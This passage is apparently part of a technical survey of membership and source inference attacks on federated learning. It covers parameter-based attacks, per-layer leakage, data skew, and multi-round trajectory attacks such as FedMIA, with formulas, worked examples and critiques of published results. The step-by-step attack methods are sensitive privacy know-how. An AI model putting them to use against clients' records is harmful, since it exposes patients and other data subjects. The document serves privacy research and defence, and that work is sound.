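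Parameters can reveal more than the loss does, for example when the network uses features that are predictive only in the training set. Suppose a few of a clinic's high-risk slides happen to carry the same ink mark, and the network learns to treat the mark as a sign of high risk. Its output on a typical slide may look normal, but someone with the parameters can find the part of the network that responds to ink and check which slides activate it. *Stolen Memories* (Leino and Fredrikson, 2019) bases an attack on such idiosyncratic uses of features and reports that it can identify members with high precision even when a model's outputs appear to generalise well.

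Carlini and colleagues added gradient norms, which measure only the size of the gradient, to their LiRA attack and to a simple loss threshold. The AUC rose in both cases, but at low false positive rates the gradient norms gave no improvement over the model's confidence. Nasr and colleagues' accuracy figures therefore do not show that gradients help an attacker identify particular patients with few false positives.

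The weights can provide that kind of evidence in another way. If a client trains a head with plain gradient steps on one record at a time, its final weights are

$$W_T = W_0 - \eta \sum_{t} \left(p^{(t)} - y^{(t)}\right) h^{(t)\top}$$

where $t$ counts the steps. Apart from the starting point $W_0$, everything in the head is a weighted sum of members' feature vectors. Non-members contribute nothing to this sum.

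Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues (2025), in *ImpMIA*, used a similar property of deep networks. For certain networks, theory shows that once every training record is correctly classified, further training in very small steps moves the parameters $\theta$, apart from their overall scale, towards

$$\theta = \sum_i \lambda_i\, g_i$$

Here $g_i$ is the gradient of record $i$'s margin, the amount by which the score of its correct class exceeds the next highest score. The coefficient $\lambda_i$ is positive only for the members closest to the decision boundary. The attacker computes $g_i$ for every candidate, finds the coefficients that best reproduce the actual parameters, and ranks the candidates by their coefficients. The candidates must include at least part of the training set, but the attacker does not need to train shadow models.

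Golbari and colleagues tested the attack on ResNet-18 networks trained for 400 epochs. In one comparison using the ten-class image dataset CINIC-10, members and non-members came from the same source and the attackers knew the training settings. At a false positive rate of 0.01%, LiRA found 7.6% of the members and the new attack found 3.7%. In another comparison, the attackers did not know the training settings, and most of the non-members came from a different image dataset. LiRA then found 2.3% of the members and the new attack found 5.3%. An attack based on the gradient norm found only 0.09%, although its AUC of 0.85 was close to the others' 0.87 and 0.88.

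The first comparison is closer to a federation server's position, since the server knows how many records each client has and often sets the learning rate and number of epochs. If the server also has similar records to train shadow models on, LiRA remains the stronger attack. A server without such records can still learn something from the weights alone if it has a pool of candidates.

A small head would limit the weight-based attack, because the coefficients have a unique solution only if there are fewer candidates than parameters. A full network with millions of parameters easily meets this condition, but the sketch-recognition head described earlier has only 12,810 parameters.

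### Leakage from individual layers

If some layers hold most of the membership evidence, clients could protect their records by keeping those layers to themselves. Nasr and colleagues attacked AlexNet one layer at a time to see where the evidence lies:

| Layer of AlexNet | Attack on the layer's output | Attack on the layer's gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Last | 74.6% | 75.1% |
| Second to last | 74.1% | 74.6% |
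| Third to last | 72.9% | 73.5% |
| Fourth to last | not reported | 72.6% |

Later layers leak more membership information than early ones. Nasr and colleagues attribute this to later layers having more parameters and having to link abstract features to particular classes, whereas early layers pick out simple features that occur in all pictures. Combining the outputs and gradients of all layers raised the attack's accuracy only to 75.18%, so the layers mostly leak the same information.

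The differences between layers are also small. An attacker who has the early layers but not the head cannot directly compute the early layers' gradients, because the loss depends on the head. The attacker can still compute those layers' outputs, and an attack using the output of AlexNet's second-to-last layer was 74.1% accurate. Withholding the head of this heavily overfitted network would have done little to protect the members of its training set.

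Mo, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Characterizing and Limiting Information Exposure in DNN Layers*, likewise found that the last layers individually hold more information about the training data than the first layers. They propose running the most sensitive layers in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a device's processor. This could protect a finished model on a phone, but in ordinary federated averaging the server would still receive those layers.

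### Sharing only the head

Many federations do the opposite and share only the head, on top of a frozen public network. In *HE-OFT*, Kanpak, Sav and Küpçü (2026) tested how much such a head leaks. Each client trains a head and an adapter, a small set of extra parameters inside the frozen network. The client keeps the adapter and uploads the encrypted change in its head once. The server merges the heads without decrypting them. To measure what an attacker could learn if the encryption failed, the researchers attacked the unencrypted merged heads.

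LiRA had an AUC between 0.49 and 0.53, close to guessing, on three text-classification tasks with 4, 14 and 77 classes. The test used 64 shadow federations per configuration and 2,000 candidate records. At a false positive rate of 1%, the attack found between 0.8% and 2.3% of the members. A different attack, which submits one specially altered input per candidate and uses only the predicted label, had an AUC between 0.47 and 0.52.

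One attack, the correct-means-member rule, seemed to work much better, with an AUC of 0.72 on the 77-class task, which sorts customers' banking questions by intent. But the researchers had set aside at least one record from every class that a client held, so rare classes were more common among the non-members than among the members. This broke the condition that both groups come from the same population, so the rule could separate them without any evidence of membership. LiRA avoids the problem because it compares each record with shadow-model results for that same record.

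Kanpak and colleagues attribute the low leakage to brief training, with 200 steps on thousands of examples per class. That description fits the two tasks with fewer classes, but the banking task had at most 20,000 training records for 77 classes, or fewer than 260 per class. Attacks on that task also performed close to random guessing.

Each test has about 1,000 members, too few to measure leakage reliably at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The tests also cover only heads merged from up to ten clients, whereas the server in an ordinary federation sees each client's head before averaging.

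The researchers looked for traces of single clients in the merged heads. During training, each class's row in a head changes by a weighted sum of the client's feature vectors, and the constant for that class changes by the sum of the weights. Dividing the first change by the second gives a weighted average of the client's features. When only one client held a class, this average was slightly more similar to the closest record of that class than to the closest record of another class. The difference was 0.012 in cosine similarity, which runs from −1 to 1, and was too small to identify a record or even a class.

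Sharing more of the network increased the leakage. When Kanpak and colleagues merged and disclosed the adapters as well as the heads, LiRA's AUC on the banking task rose to 0.58, and it found 4.3% to 5.3% of the members at a false positive rate of 1%. On CIFAR-100, the AUC for the adapters and heads together was 0.69, but they did not attack the head alone.

### Heads trained on few examples

The amount of data per class may matter as much as the choice of layer. Tobaben, Ito and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Dataset Properties on Membership Inference Vulnerability of Deep Transfer Learning*, analysed a simplified head that stores the average feature vector of each class and scores a new record by its similarity to that average. If a class has $S$ training records, each contributes a share of $1/S$ to the average. Being a member therefore shifts a record's score by an amount proportional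 to $1/S$. The choice of the other records also makes the score vary at random, by an amount proportional to $1/\sqrt{S}$. The attacker's signal relative to this noise is

$$\frac{1/S}{1/\sqrt{S}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{S}}$$

At a fixed false positive rate, the attack's advantage shrinks in the same proportion once $S$ is large, so four times as many records per class should halve it.

Tobaben and colleagues then trained real heads on frozen image networks and attacked them with LiRA, using 256 shadow models. Average leakage followed this pattern closely and tended to be higher with more classes. So a hospital that trains a head on a few dozen patients per diagnosis cannot rely on the near-chance attack results for heads trained on thousands of examples.

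Additional data did less to protect the most exposed records. On a two-class set of tissue images, quadrupling the number of records per class reduced the highest individual leakage by only about 30%. The researchers also extrapolated from smaller experiments to estimate how much data would bring leakage down to the level allowed by differential privacy, which uses noise to limit how much any one record can change the result of training. For a moderately strong guarantee ($\varepsilon = 1$), the average record would need about 19,000 examples per class at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The most exposed record would need about 7 million, even at the much looser false positive rate of 10%.

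### Sharing only the feature extractor

*CRIP* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for clients with very different pictures, such as photographs and sketches. Each client keeps the head of its network and uploads the rest, the feature extractor. The server sends every extractor to all the other clients, so each client can examine the others' extractors individually.

The researchers tested these extractors with a shadow-model attack. The attacker started from the same public ResNet-18 as the target client and trained the shadow model with the same settings, on different pictures from the same kind of source. The attack used the output of each channel in the last convolutional layer, averaged over the picture, instead of probabilities.

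Across three image datasets, the attack's average AUC was between 0.50 and 0.53. At a false positive rate of 1%, it identified between 1.1% and 2.3% of the members. The membership advantage was between 0.06 and 0.09, but the researchers calculated it at the best-performing threshold, so even guessing would score above zero on a limited sample.

This is much lower than the 74.1% accuracy on the second-to-last layer of AlexNet. The two experiments differ in the network, the training and the attack, so it is unclear which of these made the extractors safer. Jiang and colleagues started from a network that already recognised many kinds of objects and trained it for only 40 epochs at a low learning rate, so it may have retained little information about individual pictures.

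Their attack also used only the averaged outputs of one layer, and they caution that the result does not guarantee privacy against other attacks. Unlike LiRA, the attack did not compare each picture with shadow-model results for that same picture. It did not examine the parameters directly either. Every client starts from the same public weights, so an attacker can subtract those weights from an uploaded extractor and search the difference for traces of members.

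## Why models trained on one client's data overfit

In federated learning, most of the gap between a model's loss on its training records and its loss on other records arises during local training, when each client trains only on its own records between averaging rounds. A client usually has few records, which often differ from other clients' records, and it may train on them several times before it uploads.

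"Other records" can mean records that no client holds or records that another client holds. Records that no client holds have influenced no model in the federation, so comparing members with them shows whether a model reveals that any client trained on a record. Records that another client holds have influenced that client's local models and, through averaging, the global model from which every client starts the next round. Comparing members with these records shows whether a model reveals which client trained on a record.

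### Few records, skewed data and many epochs

A model with a single parameter is enough to show how each cause works. Suppose clinics A and B, with $n$ patients each, want to predict the dose of a drug, and their model predicts the same dose $w$ for everyone. The loss is the squared error. Doses have variance $\sigma^2$ within each clinic, but the average dose is $\mu_A$ in clinic A's population and $\mu_B$ in clinic B's. The first global model, $w_0$, lies halfway between the two. Local training then moves clinic A's model a fraction $f$ of the way towards the average of its own patients' doses $x_i$:

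$$w = (1-f)\,w_0 + f\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_i x_i$$

Each training patient's dose has a weight of $f/n$ in $w$, which pulls the prediction towards that patient. A new patient from the same population has no such influence. In the squared error, $x^2 - 2xw + w^2$, only the middle term differs on average between the two groups, and the generalisation gap is

$$R_{\text{gen}} = \frac{2f\sigma^2}{n}$$

With 20 patients instead of 200, each patient makes up ten times as much of the average, and the gap is ten times as large. More epochs increase $f$. If each epoch covers 10% of the remaining distance, $f$ is 0.10 after one epoch and 0.65 after ten.

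Data skew does not appear in this formula, because it compares patients from the same population. It matters when the comparison is with clinic B's patients. Clinic A's local model has a higher loss on them than on its own training patients, by

$$\frac{2f\sigma^2}{n} + f\,(\mu_A - \mu_B)^2$$

With 20 patients, ten epochs, a variance of 1 and clinic averages that differ by half a standard deviation, the first term is 0.065 and the second is 0.163. Adding patients would shrink only the first term. Clinic A's model also does better on clinic A patients it has never seen, so the second term is not overfitting in the strict sense. It can reveal which clinic probably treated a patient without revealing whether the patient was in the training set.

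When the server averages the two local models, each patient's weight falls from $f/n$ to $f/2n$, which halves the gap. With $K$ equal clients, the gap falls to $1/K$ of its local size. In this symmetrical example, the global model also fits both clinics' training patients equally well, so only the local models carry information about which clinic a patient came from.

A deep network can fit a client's data much more closely than this one-parameter model can, because it has enough parameters to fit individual records. Skew can then also increase overfitting in the strict sense. A hospital with 500 patients may have only five with a particular diagnosis, and Tobaben and colleagues found that leakage rises as the number of examples per class falls.

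### Attributing a record to a client

Hu, Salcic and colleagues (2021), in *Source Inference Attacks in Federated Learning*, turned the differences between local models into an attack. An honest-but-curious server starts with a record that it already knows to be in someone's training set, perhaps from a membership inference attack. It computes the loss of every client's local model on that record and attributes the record to the client with the lowest loss. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Source Inference Attacks*, published the full proof behind this rule, which uses Bayes' theorem:

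1. Before it looks at the models, the server considers all $K$ clients equally likely, so each has a probability of $1/K$.
2. Training is partly random. The proof assumes that it produces parameters $\theta$ with a probability proportional to $e^{-L/\gamma}$, where $L$ is the total loss on the client's training records and $\gamma$ measures how random the training is. Parameters that fit the training records well are therefore more likely.
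3. If client $k$ trained on the record $z$, then $L$ includes the loss on $z$; otherwise it does not. Comparing the two cases multiplies the odds that client $k$ is the source by
$$e^{\left(\ell_k^{\text{ref}} - \ell(\theta_k, z)\right)/\gamma}$$
Here $\ell_k^{\text{ref}}$ is roughly the loss that client $k$'s model would have had on $z$ without training on it.
4. The further a client's loss lies below this reference, the more likely the client is to be the source. If the reference is the same for all clients, the most likely source is the client with the lowest loss.

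Suppose three clinics' models assign probabilities of 0.90, 0.60 and 0.50 to the correct class of a record. Their losses are 0.11, 0.51 and 0.69, so the server picks the first clinic, which has the lowest loss, as the record's source. If we set $\gamma = 1$ and assume equal references, the evidence for each clinic is proportional to $e^{-\ell}$, which is the probability its model assigned to the correct class. Dividing each probability by their sum, 2.0, gives 45%, 30% and 25%. The server's pick is better than a one-in-three guess, but the record is still more likely to have come from one of the other two clinics. If training is less random, with $\gamma = 0.5$, the same losses give 57%, 25% and 18%.

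When data is skewed across clients, their references differ. Suppose the first clinic treats this disease so often that its model would have given the correct class a probability of 0.88 without the record, while the other two clinics' models would have given 0.40 and 0.50. The factors are now 0.90/0.88, 0.60/0.40 and 0.50/0.50, or 1.02, 1.50 and 1.00, so the second clinic becomes the most likely source at 43%. Under the lowest-loss rule, the server would still choose the first. Hu and colleagues interpret the reference as the average loss of the other clients' models, which is reasonable when the clients have similar data. Otherwise, the server would need a separate reference for each client, for example from shadow models.

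### Source inference experiments

The 2023 experiments used ten clients, so random guessing would be right 10% of the time. The server tried to attribute 100 training records from each client over 20 rounds. The researchers divided the data with a Dirichlet distribution, a random way of dealing out records whose parameter $\alpha$ controls the skew. At $\alpha = 100$ all clients have nearly the same mix of classes, while at $\alpha = 0.1$ a client may have records from little more than one class. The table gives success rates for clients that upload local models, averaged over five repetitions:

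| Data | α = 100, 1 epoch | α = 100, 10 epochs | α = 1, 1 epoch | α = 1, 10 epochs | α = 0.1, 1 epoch | α = 0.1, 10 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, 10 classes | 19.2% | 18.9% | 28.5% | 28.5% | 53.6% | 51.7% |
| Handwritten digits, 10 classes | 12.1% | 13.5% | 23.7% | 22.1% | 58.4% | 42.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16.6% | 51.1% | 26.3% | 55.8% | 56.8% | 62.5% |
| Purchases, 100 classes | 15.6% | 28.2% | 31.4% | 34.8% | 67.1% | 66.2% |

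These figures are somewhat optimistic because they come from the most successful round of each run, and the operator of a real server would not know which round that was.

The attack's success rate rises steeply with skew on every dataset, even when clients upload a single gradient instead of a trained model. In that case, the server applies each gradient to the global model before computing the loss. On CIFAR-10, the success rate in this setting rises from 17.6% at $\alpha = 100$ to 58.3% at $\alpha = 0.1$. Hu and colleagues explain that a client with mostly deer pictures produces a model that classifies deer well but the other clients' dogs and trucks badly.

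That explanation does not require the model to remember any particular picture. Suppose ten equally large clients draw their mixes of ten classes from the same Dirichlet distribution, and an attacker who knows the mixes always guesses that a record belongs to the client with the largest share of its class. This attacker would be right about 11% of the time at $\alpha = 100$, 27% at $\alpha = 1$ and 54% at $\alpha = 0.1$. With one local epoch, the real attack was right 12–19%, 24–29% and 54–58% of the time at the same values of $\alpha$ on the three ten-class datasets. Most of the rise in accuracy with skew could therefore come from the mix of classes. The attack would probably also attribute a new deer picture to the client with the deer pictures, even though no client had trained on it.

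The effect of local epochs at $\alpha = 100$ is better evidence of overfitting, because an image's class is almost no help in identifying its source at that setting. On CIFAR-10, the attack's success rate rose from 16.6% with one epoch to 47.8% with five and 51.1% with ten. The local models must have fitted their own images more closely than other images of the same classes.

More epochs did not always have this effect. In the 2021 experiments by Hu and colleagues, increasing local epochs from two to six made the attack more successful on CIFAR-10, tissue images and location records. It made little difference on handwritten digits, purchases and synthetic data, which the researchers attribute to extra epochs not increasing overfitting in every model. In the 2023 experiments, overfitting rose sharply with epochs only on CIFAR-10. On the most skewed handwritten-digit data, ten epochs reduced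 the attack's success from 58.4% to 42.3%. Hu and colleagues suspect that the extra training helped each local model recognise the other clients' digits too, which made the losses harder to tell apart.

How easily a model can overfit a task seems to matter more than the number of epochs. At $\alpha = 1$ with ten epochs, the global model's training accuracy exceeded its test accuracy by 26 points on CIFAR-10, but by only half a point on handwritten digits. The attack succeeded 55.8% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 22.1% of the time on handwritten digits, where it did no better than the attacker who knows only the mixes of classes.

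The researchers measured a local model's overfitting as its accuracy on the client's training records minus its accuracy on a federation-wide test set. With skewed data, this measure counts differences between clients as overfitting. If a clinic's model scores 99% on its training patients, 90% on new patients of its own and 70% on patients from all clinics, its generalisation gap is 9 points, but this measure gives 29. The finding that skew is the main cause of overfitting in these federations therefore depends partly on this measure. An accuracy gap can also miss a growing difference between training and test loss. On the purchase data at $\alpha = 100$, attack success nearly doubled between one and ten epochs without a comparable rise in measured overfitting.

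### Membership inference under skew

Source inference assumes that the server already knows the record is in some client's training set. In *United We Defend*, Bai, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied the harder problem of telling whether a record belongs to a particular client. Before adding defences, they attacked federations of ten clients that trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 for 100 rounds, with one local epoch per round. All their attacks use models from many rounds. The table shows three of these attacks, giving the AUC and then the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The skew increases from left to right, and $\beta$ plays the same role as $\alpha$ above.

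| Attack | No skew | β = 10 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedMIA-II | 0.83 / 12.6% | 0.85 / 26.5% | 0.91 / 58.6% | 0.96 / 76.0% |
| Average loss over rounds | 0.66 / 10.8% | 0.71 / 19.3% | 0.84 / 34.5% | 0.89 / 49.9% |
| Speed at which the loss changes | 0.80 / 5.0% | 0.79 / 1.2% | 0.69 / 0.6% | 0.61 / 0.4% |

FedMIA-II measures how closely a client's updates point in the direction that would lower the loss on a record. It uses the other clients' updates to estimate how closely they would align if the client had not trained on that record. *FedMIA* (2025), which introduced the attack, describes it as robust to non-IID data, but here skew made it far stronger. At the highest skew, it identified about three quarters of the client's members while wrongly flagging one non-member in a thousand.

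Skew does not help every attack. The AUC of the attack based on how quickly the loss changes fell from 0.80 to 0.61. Leakage also does not always rise steadily with skew. On CIFAR-10, FedMIA-II found 0.5% of the members without skew, 47.2% at $\beta = 1$ and 31.2% at the stronger skew of $\beta = 0.5$.

These results depend on the choice of non-members. Bai and colleagues distinguish two kinds, and their test used 1,000 records from outside the federation and 9,000 from other clients. Without skew, the other clients' records are harder to tell from members, because averaging passes on what those clients learned from them. With skew, they also come from a different mix of classes than the target client's records, so an attack can partly separate the two groups without detecting membership.

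However, the mix of classes cannot explain the whole 76%. If the 1,000 outside records are spread evenly over the 100 classes, each class has about ten, and flagging even one entire class would use up the permitted false positives. The attack must therefore have found evidence about individual records. The combined figures do not show how much of the rise from 13% to 76% comes from a closer fit to the client's records and how much from an easier comparison. Separate results for the two groups of non-members would show how much each contributed.

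### Client dataset size and model complexity

Varying the amount of data without varying the mix of classes avoids this difficulty. In *Addressing Membership Inference Attack in Federated Learning with Model Compression*, Németh, Lozano and colleagues (2023) did this with ten clients and the CIFAR images. Clients typically had between 1,000 and 10,000 images each, and every client's images were split equally among the classes. Membership inference worked less well on clients with more data, as the one-parameter model would predict.

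The other factor is model complexity. Németh and colleagues state explicitly in the later version of their paper, *Privacy and Accuracy Implications of Model Complexity and Integration*, that more complex models are more vulnerable. The earlier abstract is easy to misread on this point. It says the attacks' effectiveness "negatively correlates with the size of the client datasets and model complexity", which seems to mean that larger models leak less. But the proposed remedy is to give clients smaller models, which would make no sense if larger models leaked less.

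In that version, some clients train a network with 100,000 parameters and the rest train a reduced one with 30,000. The researchers compared nine ways of fitting the small networks into the server's large one, and averaged the AUC of three attacks. On CIFAR-10, the average AUC ranged from 50.8% to 52.3% when two of the ten clients had the large network, and from 52.4% to 53.1% when eight did. On CIFAR-100, it ranged from 51.6% to 53.4% with two and from 52.9% to 53.9% with eight.

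The differences are consistent in direction but small, and all the values are close to what guessing would give. Both networks are tiny by current standards, and the clients trained on randomly cropped and flipped pictures, which makes it harder to fit any one picture exactly. The large networks had also learned more, and a model that has learned little from its training records can leak little about them. With only two large clients, the clients' average accuracy on CIFAR-10 was as low as 32% under some of the nine methods, compared with at least 67% when eight clients had the large network.

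Evidence from outside federated learning is also mixed on whether larger models leak more. Nasr and colleagues compared two networks but could not separate the effect of size from that of how closely each network fit its training data. *ML-Doctor* (2021), which attacked centrally trained image classifiers, found no clear relation between a model's complexity and the success of the attacks. Models trained on more complex datasets leaked more, which the paper attributes to the difficulty of generalising on those datasets. A larger network has more capacity to fit a client's individual records, but how much of that capacity it uses depends on the data and the training.

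## What an observer gains from repeated uploads

A client that takes part in 100 rounds uploads 100 local models, all trained on the same records. The server also has the global model each one started from, so in every round it can measure how much the client's training lowered the loss on a given record. A trajectory attack infers membership from changes in a record's loss, confidence or gradient over many rounds.

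### A member's loss from round to round

Suppose that client $k$ takes a single step on all its $n_k$ records. Let $g(z)$ be the gradient of the global model's loss on a record $z$. The client moves the parameters against the average gradient of its own records $z_i$, so the loss on $z$ falls by approximately

$$\eta\; g(z) \cdot \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_i g(z_i)$$

If $z$ is a member, its own gradient is one of the terms in the sum and adds $\eta \lVert g(z) \rVert^2 / n_k$ to the fall in its loss. This contribution is never negative, and non-members lack it. Averaging then dilutes the client's influence, so the member's loss rises part of the way back before the next round of local training lowers it again.

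The invented figures below show the loss on two records before and after one client's local training. The client trained on record A but not on record B.

| Round | A, before | A, after | B, before | B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.60 | 1.20 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| 40 | 1.10 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| 60 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| 80 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.12 |

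Someone who has only the last local model sees losses of 0.10 and 0.12, which are too close to tell the two records apart. The server sees that local training lowered the loss on A by an average of 0.34 per round, and the loss on B by about 0.01. Record B is easy to classify, and its loss falls as the global model improves. An attacker who uses a single loss threshold would mistake easy records for members, but can avoid most of these mistakes by comparing the loss on the same record before and after local training.

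Averaging over repeated uploads also reduces random variation. Suppose that the fall in loss follows a bell curve with the same spread for members and non-members, and that the average member's fall is larger by half a standard deviation. In one round, the best threshold gives a membership advantage of 0.20, and an attacker who sets the threshold for a false positive rate of 0.1% identifies 0.5% of the members. If the attacker averages 16 rounds and the random variation is independent between rounds, the spread shrinks to a quarter. The advantage rises to 0.68, and the attacker identifies 14% of the members at the same false positive rate. Real rounds are correlated because the client keeps training on the same records. With a correlation of 0.25 between any two rounds, the advantage would be only 0.35.

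This signal is a form of overfitting, since each local model fits its members slightly better than comparable non-members. But a trajectory attack adds up the small gaps across many models, so it can succeed even when the gap in each model, including the final one, is too small to exploit alone. The gaps also tend to grow during training. Bai and colleagues found that in 100-round federations, the average losses of members and non-members moved much further apart after about round 60.

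### The first federated experiments

Nasr and colleagues published an early test of repeated observation in 2018. Four clients each uploaded a model after every epoch. The researchers used the same neural network they had used to attack finished models, but gave it information from several rounds at once. They limited it to five rounds because they lacked computing power. The table compares the attack's accuracy against a finished model trained outside a federation with its accuracy when run by the server and by one of the clients.

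| Data and network | Finished stand-alone model | Server | Another client |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, AlexNet | 75.1% | 85.1% | 73.1% |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 74.3% | 79.2% | 72.2% |
| Hospital stays | 68.3% | 66.4% | 62.4% |
| Purchases | 73.4% | 72.4% | 65.8% |

On the pictures, the server did better than an attacker with a finished model. Part of the difference may be due to each client training on 30,000 pictures, while the stand-alone models trained on 50,000. On the two tabular datasets the server did slightly worse, even though the clients again had fewer records than the stand-alone models. Nasr and colleagues attribute this to averaging, which reduces each client's influence. The server sees every local model separately, but each one starts from an average that has already lost some of the previous round's fit to the client's records.

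In *SoK*, Pêra, Carvalho and colleagues (2026) found that attacks on models trained on simple tabular data did only slightly better than guessing, even when the models were overfitted. Weak attacks could still expose many of the people whose records had a unique combination of values.

On AlexNet, the server's attack was 57.4% accurate with snapshots from epochs 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25, and 85.1% accurate with snapshots from epochs 100, 150, 200, 250 and 300. Both attacks used five snapshots, so the improvement came from their timing. Nasr and colleagues suggest that a network first learns features common to the whole dataset and only later fits the outliers.

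A client's attack became less accurate as the number of clients grew, falling from 89.0% with two clients to 78.1% with three and 67.2% with five. With two equally large clients, each can recover the other's local model exactly, so it can observe as much as the server. These accuracies are probably too high for a typical federation because the clients' pictures overlapped. Four clients with 30,000 pictures each hold 120,000 in total, but CIFAR-100 has only 60,000, so the average picture was in at least two clients' training sets and influenced the global model more than a record held by one client would.

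All these attackers followed the protocol. A server or client that interferes with training can raise the leakage further.

### Other clients as a reference

A large fall in loss on a record is evidence of membership only if the loss would have fallen less had the model not trained on that record. LiRA makes this comparison with shadow models. The attack in *FedMIA*, presented at a computer vision conference in 2025, instead uses the other clients' uploads and needs no extra data. If the clients hold different records, at most one of them trained on any given record, and the other clients' uploads show how a model develops without it.

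The server carries out the attack in three steps:

1. In each round $t$, it computes the gradient of the global model's loss on the record and measures how closely each client's upload, expressed as a gradient, points in the same direction. This gives a cosine similarity $M_k^t$ for each client $k$.
2. It calculates the mean $\mu_t$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t$ of the similarities for all clients except the target, after removing any extremely high value, which might come from a client that did train on the record.
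3. It calculates the proportion of a bell curve with this mean and standard deviation that lies below the target's similarity, and averages the result over all $T$ rounds:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \Phi\!\left(\frac{M_{\text{target}}^t - \mu_t}{\sigma_t}\right)$$

$\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the other clients' similarities in a round have a mean of 0.010 and a standard deviation of 0.005, a target similarity of 0.020 is two standard deviations above the mean and scores 0.98 for that round. A typical non-member scores about 0.5. Because no round can contribute more than 1, a record needs a high similarity in many rounds to get a high final score. A second version of the attack uses the loss instead of the similarity and treats low values as evidence of membership.

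The filter in step 2 removes values more than three standard deviations above the mean. With ten clients it never removes anything, because none of nine values can lie more than $\sqrt{8} \approx 2.83$ standard deviations from their mean. This does little harm, because if another client trained on the record, that client's high similarity raises the mean and correctly makes the target look less like the source.

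The main experiments used ten clients and 300 rounds, with CIFAR-100 and DermNet, a collection of skin-disease photographs. The table gives the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 0.1% for attacks that measure the same quantity once, average it over many rounds, or also compare it with the other clients.

| Data and network | Quantity | One round | Many rounds | Many rounds and other clients |
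|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, AlexNet | Loss | 0.2% | 25.3% | 53.8% |
| CIFAR-100, AlexNet | Gradient similarity | 7.3% | 54.7% | 67.0% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | Loss | 0.4% | 16.8% | 57.4% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | Gradient similarity | 5.5% | 44.0% | 68.7% |
| DermNet, AlexNet | Loss | 0.3% | 22.8% | 48.2% |
| DermNet, AlexNet | Gradient similarity | 9.5% | 41.0% | 62.3% |
| DermNet, ResNet-18 | Loss | 0.3% | 32.2% | 35.6% |
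| DermNet, ResNet-18 | Gradient similarity | 0.7% | 19.9% | 31.8% |

This is better evidence for the value of repeated uploads than Nasr and colleagues' results, because the data, network and measured quantity stay the same from one column to the next. In every row, observing many rounds at least quadrupled the share of members identified. The AUC alone would not have shown the full gain. For the loss attack over many rounds on DermNet and ResNet-18, it was only 0.52, although the attack identified almost a third of the members with very few false positives.

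The attack using gradient similarity grew stronger through most of training, then weakened by about 5 percentage points after round 200. This may be because, under the formula for the fall in loss, a member's own contribution is proportional to its squared gradient, which shrinks as the network fits the record. The attack was also stronger with more local epochs and with more clients, which give the server more models to compare. In Nasr and colleagues' experiments, however, more clients weakened an attack by one of the participants.

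The size of the effect is uncertain. In Bai and colleagues' federation without skew, the same attack on the same network and pictures identified about 12% of the members, compared with 68.7% in the original paper. Their federation ran for 100 rounds instead of 300, and most of their non-members were other clients' records, which are harder to tell from members. Either difference could explain much of the drop, but neither paper separates their effects.

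### Newer trajectory attacks and Res-MIA

Bai and colleagues also tested SeqMIA, which follows several measures of a model's output on a record, instead of one, and trains a network to recognise the sequences typical of members. It had the highest AUC of their seven attacks, 0.89, and identified 10.6% of the members at a false positive rate of 0.1%. It also relies on local models treating records they trained on differently from other records, so it depends on overfitting in those models, even if the final global model has a small gap.

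An outsider who never saw the intermediate models can try to imitate them. *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools* (2025) describes an attack that trains a new model to reproduce the target's outputs (distillation) and saves a copy after each epoch. The attacker computes a record's loss on every copy and gives the resulting series to a classifier trained on shadow models. The series reflects how the new model learned, which may differ from how the original did. A federation's server has the actual intermediate models, so it does not need to imitate them.

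*Res-MIA* (Zare and Shamsinejadbabaki, 2026) also uses only the final global model, but tracks how the model's confidence changes as a picture loses detail. The attacker halves the resolution of a 32 × 32 picture five times, until only its average colour remains, and enlarges each result to the original size. After each step, the attacker records the model's confidence in the class it first predicted. Zare and Shamsinejadbabaki expect confidence to fall further for members, because an overfitted network relies on fine details of its training pictures.

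The attack was tested on a ResNet-18 that ten clients had trained on CIFAR-10, using 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members. It had an AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.75 for a simple loss attack. When it found 80% of the members, it wrongly flagged 19% of the non-members, compared with 38% for the loss attack. The reported results don't include a true positive rate at a very low false positive rate.

Zare and Shamsinejadbabaki describe the signal as overfitting to fine detail. The success of the loss attack suggests that the model had overfitted to some degree, but they give only its test accuracy, about 85%, so the size of the gap is unknown. Their scoring formula also makes the explanation harder to check. If $c_k$ is the confidence after $k$ steps, the average fall per step is

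$$\frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5}(c_{k-1} - c_k) = \frac{c_0 - c_5}{5}$$

The intermediate values cancel, leaving only the confidence on the original picture and on a patch of uniform colour. But the AUC fell to 0.72 when the researchers enlarged the shrunken pictures with a smoother method. By this formula, the choice of method should hardly matter, because both methods turn a single colour into practically the same patch. It is therefore unclear what produced the higher AUC.

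### What averaging and secure aggregation hide

A server that uses secure aggregation receives only the sum of the clients' uploads, so it cannot compare one client with another. *FedMIA* acknowledges that secure aggregation blocks its attack, but describes the added computation and communication as an obstacle in practice.

Bai and colleagues tested the effect of averaging clients' models by attacking the combined model of a group of undefended clients. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the share of members that the gradient-similarity attack identified fell from 12.4% on a single client to 1.5%, and SeqMIA's share fell from 10.6% to zero. The attack that averages a record's loss over the rounds did not weaken, identifying 13.3% of members compared with 10.5% on a single client. Averaging the models hides the differences between clients, but the global model can still have unusually low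 losses on records that one of them used.

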